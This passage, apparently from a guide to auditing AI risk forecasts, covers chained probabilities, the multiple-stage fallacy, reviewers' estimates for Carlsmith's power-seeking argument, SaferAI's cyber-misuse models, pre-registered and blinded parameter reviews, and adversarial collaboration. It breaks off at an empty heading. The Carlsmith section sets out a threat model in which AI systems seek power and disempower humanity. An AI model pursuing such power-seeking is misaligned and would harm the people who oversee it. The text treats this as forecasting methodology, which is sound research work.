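Splitting a step with an 80% chance into two equally likely parts gives each part about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Splitting six 80% steps this way gives twelve steps, and the total probability is still 26%. Likewise, the probabilities of the two halves of a 5% route must add up to 5%. The result changes wrongly when someone splits a step and gives each part the whole step's probability. So when someone adds a step, an auditor first needs to check whether the old estimates already allowed for it.

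The other common mistake is to estimate each step on its own. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance if they are careless and a 25% chance if they are careful. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying six of these gives 5%. The correct answer is 37%, nearly all of it from the careless case. Each step that happens is evidence of carelessness, so the conditional probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 80%, 90%, 94%, 95% and 95% for the rest. A forecaster therefore has to give the sixth step a 95% chance if the first five happen, even though its chance looks like 60% today.

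Dependence can also make a model overstate the risk. If an early accident frightens governments into acting, the next step becomes less likely, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives too high a result. The formula for independent routes also gives too high a result when the routes share a cause. Three 5% routes that all depend on the same failure may have a combined probability of only 5%, because they would succeed or fail together.

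### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in 2021, presents an argument for catastrophe by 2070 with six premises. It assigns each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can afford to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
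| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some unsafe systems seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until humanity has lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

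The chain of premises leaves out some routes to disaster. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a commenter quoted Carlsmith as saying he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. The commenter also objected that the 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too high.

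*Power seeking AI and existential risk* recounts that a year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, after realising how frightened he would be if such AI existed. As in the example of the careless developers, the difficulty is that a forecaster has to imagine having already watched the early steps happen. The revision changed his judgement but not the six premises, so it belongs in a different row of the record from any proposal to add or remove a step.

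### Which way the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, solicited reviews of the draft and asked reviewers for comments and rough probabilities for the premises (*Alignment report reviewer questions*). Carlsmith collected the answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and later added a review by superforecasters, which the forecasting company Good Judgment organised. All figures are percentages.

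| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | Over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
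| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99 | 50 | – | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
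| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Five of the twelve individual reviewers gave a higher overall risk than Carlsmith and seven gave a lower one (sign test, p = 0.77). Their estimates for the premises are split more evenly. Of the 65 in the table that can be compared with Carlsmith's, 29 are higher, 27 are lower and nine are the same. The reviewers' median overall risk is about 3% and their mean is about 17%, so whether their average is above or below Carlsmith's estimate depends on whether an auditor uses the mean or the median.

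The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith in both directions within one chain of premises. The product of their first three probabilities is twice his, and the product of their last three is about a fiftieth of his. Part of the gap in the last three comes from the final premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. Removing it would hardly change his result but would make theirs 2.5 times as large.

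This balance is weak evidence that the original numbers weren't biased in either direction, because it depends on whom Open Philanthropy asked. A panel that includes both Nate Soares, who thinks catastrophe is very likely, and the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks it is almost impossible, will disagree with the model in both directions whatever its errors are.

The objections to the structure look less balanced. Soares thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. Kokotajlo shared his worry about multiplying many stages. Lifland said that the premises missed some scenarios, such as people deploying systems that don't even look attractive, and put the risk from all AI-related routes at 35% to 40%. Each of these changes would raise the estimated risk, and the three people who proposed them gave the three highest estimates on the panel. They may have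 looked harder for missing routes because the answer seemed too low. But someone who knows of routes that a model leaves out should also have a higher estimate, so the same pattern would appear without any bias. The anonymous software engineer was an exception, putting the risk at only 2% but asking for a simpler, less detailed argument, which would probably have raised the result.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

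Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

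Yudkowsky blames three errors. First, people fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, and even those who try don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw the earlier stages happen. Second, people treat a stage as required when there is a way around it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Trump's nomination, where he won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities. If an event with a 90% chance is split into 24 stages, each stage needs an average probability of 99.6%. A forecaster who won't go above 95% for any stage gets at most 29%. Yudkowsky adds that a "motivated skeptic" will be tempted to list more stages, so his claim is about selective scrutiny as well as arithmetic. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims more generally that multiplying stages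 gives answers that are systematically too low, and states 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people could later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were conditional, as he had noted in a footnote, and that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He admitted that it is hard to imagine the early stages succeeding and grasp what that would mean. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure, and he had since cut them. But he had wanted the answer to be high. Before building the model, he had set the probability at which he would sign up, and the result was lower. That is good evidence against the charge of motivated scepticism,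 though a person can make the other mistakes without any motive.

Kaufman also defended the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who pass each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting tournament did something similar all the time. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that his chain raised questions about the fallacy, but replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many conditions it depends on. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and as a case for safety as well as for catastrophe.

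These replies are right that the multiplication itself is sound. Silver's forecast is one case, which Yudkowsky chose after it had gone wrong, so it can't show how often the method fails. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also raise the answer. If a step has a 0.1% chance and a cautious forecaster writes 5%, the product is fifty times too high. The fallacy is most likely in a chain whose steps are mostly near certain. A reviewer who alleges it should name the step whose probability is too low, or the step that isn't required.

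A fairer test would ask the same people for a direct estimate and a multiplied one. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall figures that match the product of their premises, so their answers can't be used for this comparison. Kokotajlo is an exception, since his six premises multiply to 44% but he gave 65% overall. The survey of superforecasters included a question about whether the two methods gave them different answers, and in which direction. Their published overall figure of 1% is about five times the product of their median premises. This isn't evidence of the fallacy, because a different forecaster can be the median on each premise, so the product of the medians generally won't equal the median of the forecasters' products.

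### Arguments that nobody spent years on

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suspects a bias in the opposite direction. In his account, a small group of intelligent people has spent years producing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, while no group has put the same effort into arguments that it won't. A neuroscientist or engineer who finds the case implausible usually moves on to other work, so the remaining arguments look lopsided even to a fair-minded reader. Newcomers also tend to bring their own objections to people who have had years to prepare answers to them.

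Scrutiny can be selective in this way even if everyone involved checks every argument honestly, because the search as a whole can still cover one side better. This would mainly affect the evidence behind each probability in a risk model and the routes to catastrophe that the model includes, since people who expect catastrophe are more likely to think of new routes.

Sempere admits some weaknesses in his argument. He was largely reacting to his own imperfect understanding of a view that people around him held between 2016 and 2019, and he suspects he may have rationalised his unease by putting it into words. He also quotes a discussion among his forecasting team in which someone noted that a view isn't wrong just because more effort has gone into defending it, since defenders of evolution have had a similar advantage over creationists. Sempere put the risk at around 10%, twice Carlsmith's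 original figure, and was objecting to estimates such as 80%.

If he is right, paying capable outsiders to work on the sceptical case should produce arguments that change informed people's minds. The superforecasters' review was a small test of this, with mixed results. They estimated a much lower risk, as he would predict, but Carlsmith reports that their written arguments hadn't changed his own view much. The arguments may have been weak, or a short review may be no match for years of work on the other side. Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress, so their low estimates aren't a neutral standard.

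Yudkowsky's claim and Sempere's can both be true of the same model. Its long chain of steps may lower the answer while one-sided evidence raises its inputs. Sempere also says that a low product from a chain like Carlsmith's may mean that the method is biased or that catastrophe really does require many things to happen, and he would give some probability to each. He felt that people around him expected him simply to accept the first explanation. An auditor can look for evidence of both problems by checking whether anyone re-estimated the old steps after adding new ones, and by recording how many hours people spent looking for missing steps and how many they spent looking for missing routes.

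### A misuse model built from expert estimates

Cyber offence is one of the most developed areas of AI risk modelling, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026). In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it, because the attacker has to succeed at all of them.

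The team first estimated the risk without AI, using past incidents and statistics. One expert reviewed each of these baseline models, and the team typically accepted any change the expert suggested. Then nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team had approached estimated how AI would change one of the models, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters, then gave their final estimates. For most factors, the workshop summary lists arguments that AI would help attackers and arguments that it wouldn't.

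For the other eight models, the team had a language model play five different experts. When human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Replacing human experts with simulated ones therefore tends to lower the estimated risk, and a revision record should show which kind of expert supplied each number.

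This process leaves two problems for an auditor to check. Accepting nearly every suggestion keeps the modellers from picking only the changes they like, but it also carries any bias in the single reviewer's search into the model. And experts who start from a finished model may stay too close to its numbers and structure, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

The same two probabilities can give very different results depending on the model's structure. If an attacker has two techniques that each work half the time, the chance of success is 25% if the attack needs both, 75% if either will do and the attacker can try both independently, and 50% if the attacker can try only one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's general approach, has rules for choosing a structure. Modellers should leave out steps that merely help the attacker and steps whose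 failure an earlier step already covers. They should stop splitting a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than asking for one overall estimate.

The two papers are also open about what the models leave out.

| Left out | Likely effect of adding it | Stated reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to succeed that the model doesn't list | Higher risk | Simplicity |
| More attackers joining in as success gets easier | Higher risk | Ease of computation |
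| Safeguards that stop attackers from using an AI's full abilities | Lower risk | Attackers can still get around them |
| Better defences in response to AI | Lower risk | Attackers probably adopt AI faster |

Some of these omissions raise the estimates and others lower them, which is reassuring, but the choice of scenarios is more one-sided. The team modelled only attacks for which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the average increase across the nine models therefore overstates the increase for cyberattacks in general.

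SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would catch planted errors. The team falsified three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasoning to match, and warned the expert that some values might be false. The expert disputed all three. This result is encouraging, but with only three errors the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 29% to 100%, and the warning probably made the expert more careful than usual. The test also covered only numbers. To test for structural blind spots, an auditor could delete a required step from one copy of the model and a route from another, then see which omission reviewers notice more often.

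### Asking about the mirror image

Before accepting a structural change, an auditor can ask the reviewer who proposed it whether they would accept, on the same evidence, a mirror-image change that moves the risk estimate in the opposite direction. If the reviewer wants to add a required step, the mirror image is adding a way around an existing step, or a new route. If the reviewer wants to merge two steps because the chain is too long, the mirror image is merging two routes because the list of routes is too long.

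For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues expect a factor for safeguards to become more important as safeguards improve. Suppose an attack can't succeed without AI and has a 10% chance of success with it. If safeguards keep 30% of attackers from using the AI, the risk falls to 7%. A change in the opposite direction would add a small chance that attackers succeed in some way the model doesn't list. If that chance is 3%, the risk with both changes is 9.8%, close to the original 10%. A reviewer who accepts a rough guess for the safeguards but leaves out the unlisted routes for lack of data would get 7% instead, because the two changes were held to different standards.

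The same check works on whole arguments. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%. If survival requires six such steps, the risk is 74%. A reviewer who rejects the first argument because people avoid extreme probabilities should be just as suspicious of the second. The auditor can ask for both versions and have the reviewer adjust them until the probabilities of catastrophe and survival add to 100%.

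Carlsmith applied the same principle to the superforecasters' review. He reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in his view of the risk, their lower numbers should make him less confident. He became somewhat more sceptical of his view, but he had already thought lower numbers were more likely, so he didn't have to change it as much.

A reviewer can have a good reason to accept one change and reject the opposite one. For example, engineers may know that an attack requires a particular step and have no evidence of a way around it. The reviewer should still be able to say what evidence would justify the rejected change, and the auditor should enter both the change and that answer in the revision record. If the evidence turns up later, reviewers can reconsider the change without waiting for a critic who dislikes the current number to propose it again.

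## Registering a parameter review before seeing its results

In a *pre-registered parameter review*, reviewers state what evidence would change a number before they look for it. They also choose which parameters to review, how much effort to spend, which sources to use and which decision rules to follow before anyone sees the effect on the model's output. No published timeline, takeoff or risk model seems to have had such a review, so for AI forecasting the method is still a proposal based on practices in physics and psychology. Forecasters have used parts of it. Lifland estimated how quickly time-horizon doublings shorten before he looked at what his estimate implied for the forecast date, and Kokotajlo announced which trends would change his mind, but neither covered a whole model.

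### The steps in order

The reviewers first freeze the model by saving a copy of its code and inputs, and name the output that matters, such as the median date of one milestone. They then list every parameter, as they would for a sensitivity analysis, and choose which ones to review.

Each chosen parameter gets the same number of hours unless the reviewers give a good reason for a different number. One good reason is that the parameter has a large effect on the model's output. A sensitivity analysis measures that effect but also reveals its direction, so someone outside the review should run it and tell the reviewers only the size of each parameter's effect. Another good reason is that the parameter has been neglected. For example, Cotra said she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which would have justified extra hours for that parameter.

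For each parameter, the plan lists the databases, the search terms, the latest publication date and the rules for which studies count. It specifies what evidence would raise or lower the value, and by how much. It also needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a number of hours or the end of a list of search results. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, think that stopping once the answer looks right is probably the most common bias in their field.

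If several people review the same parameter, the plan should also specify how to combine their answers. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* recommends this whenever separate teams analyse the same question.

The reviewers post the dated plan on a public registry, carry out the searches and settle every value before anyone runs the model and enters each effect in the revision record.

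### A plan for algorithmic efficiency

A plan for one parameter might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Version 3.2, saved on 1 March; median date of the milestone |
| Parameter | Yearly fall in the computation needed to pretrain a language model of fixed capability |
| Present value | 3.0-fold |
| Effort | Two reviewers, 20 hours each, the same as for every other parameter |
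| Sources | Google Scholar, one preprint server and the technical reports of six named companies, up to 28 February |
| Search terms | "Language model" with "algorithmic progress", "algorithmic efficiency", "efficiency gains" or "diminishing returns" |
| Studies that count | At least ten models released over at least two years; improvements made after pretraining don't count |
| Studies that share data | Merge into one estimate by taking the geometric mean |
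| Candidate value | Median of the estimates (geometric mean of the middle two if the number is even) |
| Evidence that would raise the value | A median above 3.3 |
| Evidence that would lower it | A median below 2.7 |
| Stopping rule | Each reviewer has screened every search result or used up the 20 hours |
| Disagreements | A third person decides whether a study counts, without seeing its result |

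Suppose the search finds estimates of 2.2, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 6.0 and 20. The 2.8 and 3.0 come from the same data, so they merge into 2.9. The 20 includes improvements made after pretraining, so it doesn't count. The median of 2.2, 2.9, 4.0 and 6.0 is 3.4, which is high enough to change the value. In the rough Bio Anchors calculation, with twelve orders of magnitude to cover and computing power growing 3.6-fold a year, raising the value from 3.0 to 3.4 moves the date about seven months earlier.

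Slightly different rules could have changed the date. If the reviewers had counted the estimate of 20, the median would have been 4.0 and the date would have moved 15 months earlier. If they had instead rejected the estimate of 6.0, for example because it came from too few models, the median would have been 2.9 and the date wouldn't have moved. All three choices are defensible, so someone who saw the dates first could pick the one they liked. The real dispute over whether algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold or at least sixteenfold a year is also partly about what to count.

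### Hiding the output

Nobody can anticipate every decision or programming bug, so researchers who follow a registered plan will still make some choices knowing how they affect the results. Garret Christensen, who works on research transparency at Berkeley, quotes this argument against relying on registration alone from a 2015 *Nature* essay by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter. The essay calls for wider use of *blind analysis*, which hides the result until the end so that researchers can make unplanned choices without knowing which answer those choices favour. According to Stanford News (2015), which interviewed MacCoun about the essay, a computer can add random noise or a systematic bias to the results, or scramble their labels.

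Physicists have hidden their answers from themselves in several ways. When Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the early 1930s, he needed a detector at an angle of about 340 degrees. According to Klein and Roodman, he asked his machinist to build it near that angle but not exactly at it. Dunnington needed the exact angle to calculate his answer, and he didn't learn it until he had finished everything else.

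The KTeV experiment, which measured a small difference between matter and antimatter, used a *hidden offset*. Its software displayed

shown value = s × true value + C

where s was randomly 1 or −1, and C was a random number. The typical size of C was about four times the largest value that theorists expected, so the displayed value gave almost nothing away. The team could see how much a correction mattered, but the hidden sign kept them from seeing which way it moved the result. They removed the offset one week before announcing their answer.

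A timeline model could work the same way. Suppose the true median is 72 months away, s is −1 and C is 150. The reviewers see 150 − 72 = 78. They fix a bug, which moves the true median to 81, and the display drops to 69. They now know that the fix moved the median by nine months, but not whether it made the date earlier or later. C should vary by decades, because published forecasts do. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding takes at least two parties, so a coordinator who isn't reviewing any parameters should hold s and C.

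Hiding the headline number may not be enough. The BaBar experiment measured an asymmetry between particles and their antiparticles that was visible in an ordinary graph of the data, so the team disguised the graph as well, as Klein and Roodman describe. In a timeline model, charts of research speed or time horizon by year would reveal the date, so the coordinator has to withhold those too.

*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* describes a small experiment that suggests how much blinding can matter. One experimenter compared the size of certain nerve connections in healthy animals and in animals with a form of the disease ALS. Without knowing which animals the samples came from, the experimenter found no significant difference. When the same person measured the same samples with the labels visible, the connections in the diseased animals came out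 about 20% smaller. The experimenter didn't know that anyone was studying blinding. The experiment involved only one person and one set of samples, but measuring physical objects presumably leaves less room for judgement than estimating most parameters in a takeoff model.

### When reviewers can guess the direction

Most parameters in a timeline model move the date in an obvious direction. For example, faster algorithmic progress makes it earlier. If the reviewers raise that parameter and the displayed date gets later, they can infer that the hidden sign s is −1 and then read the direction of every other change. The coordinator can prevent this by drawing a new sign for each parameter or by being the only person who runs the model. KTeV's physicists had a related difficulty because they had to remove the hidden sign early to assess their systematic errors fully.

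Hiding the output stops reviewers from adjusting parameters until the predicted date looks right. But a reviewer who thinks the date is too early can still bias every value in the same direction by choosing slightly slower growth wherever the evidence allows it.

The coordinator can reduce this problem by hiding the evidence's results as well. Reviewers would read each study's methods without the numbers and decide whether the study counts before seeing its estimate. In the example, they would judge the study behind the 6.0 without knowing that it was the highest eligible estimate. This addresses Koehler's finding that scientists rated a report's methods more highly when they agreed with its findings. It works less well for famous studies, which reviewers will recognise, and it can't help with a parameter that is based on a guess.

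Dividing the review between teams also helps. To measure the muon's magnetism, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had to measure two frequencies. A separate group measured each one and added its own hidden offset, and nobody combined the results until both groups had finished. A model's hardware and software parameters could go to separate teams in the same way. Each team could still bias its own numbers, but without knowing the other team's, it couldn't adjust them to make the model produce a particular date.

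A disguise can also give less obvious clues about the true result. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory hid their neutrino count by adding an unknown number of extra events to the data. Adding events can only raise a count, so if the total had still looked low, they would have known that the true count was low and might have searched harder for reasons they were missing neutrinos. So they also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. A coordinator who always moved the displayed date later would give reviewers the same kind of clue.

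Some models' results are already hard to hide from reviewers. The AI Futures Project has an interactive version of its model online, so a reviewer can enter a new value and immediately see the resulting date. Reviewers of a public model should at least disclose whether they have run it, as Lifland did when he reported seeing the output of a simplified version. Recruiting some reviewers who have never used the model would help more.

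### Whether registration changes what people find

The best evidence comes from *Registered Reports*, which a journal agrees to publish after reviewing the question and methods but before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of a set of psychology papers. The results supported it in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of Registered Reports.

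That comparison used a random sample of ordinary papers that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis", so they may have studied different things from the Registered Reports. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two ordinary papers and tried to count every hypothesis. Among papers with identifiable hypotheses, the results fully or partly supported an average of 78% of the hypotheses per ordinary paper and 46% per Registered Report. This gap is large, but smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found. *Registered reports in psychology across scholarly citations and public dissemination* (2025) compared 119 matched pairs and also found less bias against null results in Registered Reports.

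These comparisons can't show how much of the gap registration caused, because nobody assigned papers to the format at random. Tim Errington, who co-led a similar comparison, makes this point about it in the Center for Open Science's *Initial Evidence That Registered Reports Are Associated with Greater Research Rigor*. Researchers may choose the format for replications or for claims they already doubt, which would fail more often anyway.

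Posting a plan seems to do much less without a journal's promise to publish. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%, though the preregistered studies had larger samples. The promise may matter more than the plan, because without the promise journals and authors can still leave unwelcome results unpublished. A forecasting group could do the equivalent by committing, before anyone runs the model, to publish the new date whatever it turns out to be.

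Researchers also depart from their registered plans. Peter Clayson compared plans with finished papers in research on the brain's electrical activity, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. *Comparing dream to reality* found seven studies that used a different statistical model from the planned one, and only four disclosed the change. So someone has to check the finished review against the plan line by line. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) adds that readers shouldn't treat registration as proof of rigour, since it doesn't address many other parts of a study's design.

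None of this research measured whether registration makes a forecast more accurate, or even less lopsided. MacCoun wants researchers to test blind analysis experimentally, as they would any other treatment. A modelling group could do so by randomly assigning half of its parameters to a registered, blinded review and half to an ordinary one, then comparing how strongly the signed effects lean in one direction in each half. With twenty parameters in each half, the comparison would detect only a big difference, so several groups would need to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

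### Templates for models and simulations

Registration began with experiments, but modellers have since written their own templates. The main reason, according to the Center for Open Science's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*, is that people who run simulations can generate new data whenever they like. They can change the set-up and rerun it until the result suits them. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) describes how such changes, when undisclosed, lead to overoptimistic claims about new statistical methods.

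The template comes from Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*. Its name, ADEMP, stands for aims, data-generating mechanism, estimands, methods and performance measures. For a timeline model, the data-generating mechanism would be the equations and parameter distributions, the estimand would be the median date, and the methods would be the versions under comparison. Performance measures are harder to carry over because they usually describe how close a method gets to a truth the researcher built into the simulation, and nobody knows the true date of an AI milestone. A reviewer could register the signed effect and its random error instead.

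Siepe and colleagues also found that many simulation studies in psychology neither justify their number of runs nor report the random error, which can obscure the effect of a small revision. With 5,000 runs per version, the random error in an effect on the AI 2027 model's median was about 0.9 months. A plan to measure one-month effects would need to specify about 45,000 runs per version to reduce that error to 0.3 months.

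*Preregistration in diverse contexts* has a template for psychologists who use a model of the mind to measure things such as how cautiously a person makes decisions. It is closer to a parameter review in that its users estimate a model's parameters from data. But many of the numbers in AI risk models come from published estimates and personal judgement, so a parameter review also needs rules for searching for and selecting estimates, like those in the plan for algorithmic efficiency.

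### Objections

Modellers can register a parameter review even when their work is exploratory, because the review freezes only one version of a model for a few weeks and they can keep building the next version in the meantime. Some may still object that the work is exploratory, since nobody knows the right equations for AI progress. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) raises a similar objection about language-processing research, where theory arguably ought to come first because much of the field has observed effects without a theory to explain them.

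A narrow search can still miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman retell a physicist's story about looking for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had implied that it happened less than about once in a million decays, so the team put all its effort into reducing background noise. Then another laboratory saw the decay at a rate of about one in ten thousand. The team could have seen the signal in its own data on the first day. Reviewers should therefore reserve some hours for unplanned exploration and label whatever they find. MacCoun would label any analysis done after the reveal "post-blind" and treat it as less credible.

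A plan can also go out of date before the review is finished. At 40 hours per parameter, a review of twelve parameters takes 480 hours, or about three months of one person's work. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic could easily have arrived partway through such a review. The reviewers should split the work so that it takes weeks, finish with the evidence available at the cut-off, and enter anything newer as a separate revision. Readers then get one date from the planned review and another that includes the newer evidence. A team testing Newton's law of gravity did much the same, publishing its blind result first and its improvements to the analysis later.

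A registered plan can be wrong, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that following one strictly can lock researchers into a faulty analysis. Klein and Roodman don't think that working blind obliges anyone to publish an answer they have found to be mistaken. Combining registration with blinding helps when a plan has to change. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study that used a model of decision-making, the analyst had to depart from the registered plan because it was inconsistent. The data were still blinded, so the results couldn't have influenced the fix. A typo in the code was found only after unblinding, but there was only one way to correct it.

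The most important objection to registration, for one-directional revision, is that reviewers can register a one-sided list. Suppose a model has fifty parameters, and a fair review of all of them would move the date later for 25 and earlier for 25. A team that registers ten, eight of which it guesses will move the date later, can follow its plan perfectly and still produce a lopsided record. If the team draws the ten at random, there is only about a 7% chance of a split of eight to two or worse in either direction. The team can give parameters with large effects a higher chance of selection, as long as it sets those chances without using the direction of the effects.

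*Preregistering NLP Research* also warns that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and reveal only one. Forecasting groups can make this harder by announcing the review in public and having an outsider draw the parameters to review. The draw covers only listed parameters, so reviewers should spend part of their unplanned hours looking for factors the model leaves out.

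## Running an adversarial collaboration on a model

A registered plan can still be one-sided if everyone who writes it expects the same answer. One remedy is an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together under rules and tests they agree on in advance. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who pioneered the method, disliked how scholars in a dispute talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: the two sides work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, work together to gather it, and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

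### The rules

The participants in an adversarial collaboration have to disagree strongly but be willing to cooperate. Clark (2022) argues that scientists need a method like this because their beliefs affect how they judge research, as in Koehler's experiments, and because they choose methods and analyses that support the conclusions they prefer.

The two sides then narrow their dispute to a question they can answer with data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to rigid thinking, in two preregistered studies of 6,181 people. "Rigid" could mean many things, so the studies defined it as updating beliefs less in response to evidence.

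*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes two more rules. Each side must show that it can state the other's view fairly, and both must agree beforehand which findings would move each of them towards the other. A neutral arbiter often enforces the rules. At the end, the two sides also publish their remaining disagreements.

### Two parameters, two sides

The two sides could be people who think the model's date is too late and people who think it is too early. Each side proposes the same number of revisions in each direction, so both have to look for errors they would rather not find. A side could evade this rule by making weak proposals, so the other side may strengthen any proposal before the arbiter sees it. Each side then checks the other's evidence against the same written standard, and the arbiter decides which revisions pass. Both sides wait until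 after these decisions to write down how far they expect each revision to move the date. The arbiter then runs the model with the revisions, including the rejected ones.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The distance to a milestone is 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and growth is 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the distance by the growth rate gives a wait of 7.5 years, or 90 months. The early side expects the milestone sooner, and the late side expects it later. Both sides agree that a revision needs two valid, independent data sets.

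| Revision | Proposed by | Valid data sets | Early side's prediction | Late side's prediction | Model's result | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from 0.8 to 1.0 | Early side | 1 | 18 months earlier | 18 months earlier | 18 months earlier | Rejected |
| Distance from 6.0 to 6.4 | Early side | 2 | 6 months later | 6 months later | 6 months later | Accepted |
| Growth from 0.8 to 0.6 | Late side | 1 | 18 months later | 30 months later | 30 months later | Rejected |
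| Distance from 6.0 to 5.6 | Late side | 1 | 6 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 6 months earlier | Rejected |

The early side had offered two data sets for faster growth, but the late side noticed that one of them included improvements the parameter's definition excludes. The late side had only one data set for slower growth, plus an argument that training runs would become too expensive. The late side's two studies of the distance used the same experiments, so they counted as one. Each side might have applied the standard less strictly to its own proposal.

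The model's new date is 96 months away, because the only revision to pass was one the early side had proposed against its own view. The early side also got a prediction wrong, because it forgot that growth is in the denominator. If both sides had missed badly, the arbiter should have checked the code for a bug.

They still disagree about growth, so they publish the 96 months alongside the 77 months and 128 months that their preferred growth rates would give. They also publish what would change their minds. The late side will accept a growth rate of 1.0 if a second valid data set gives at least 0.9, and the early side will accept 0.6 if it gives 0.7 or less.

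### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

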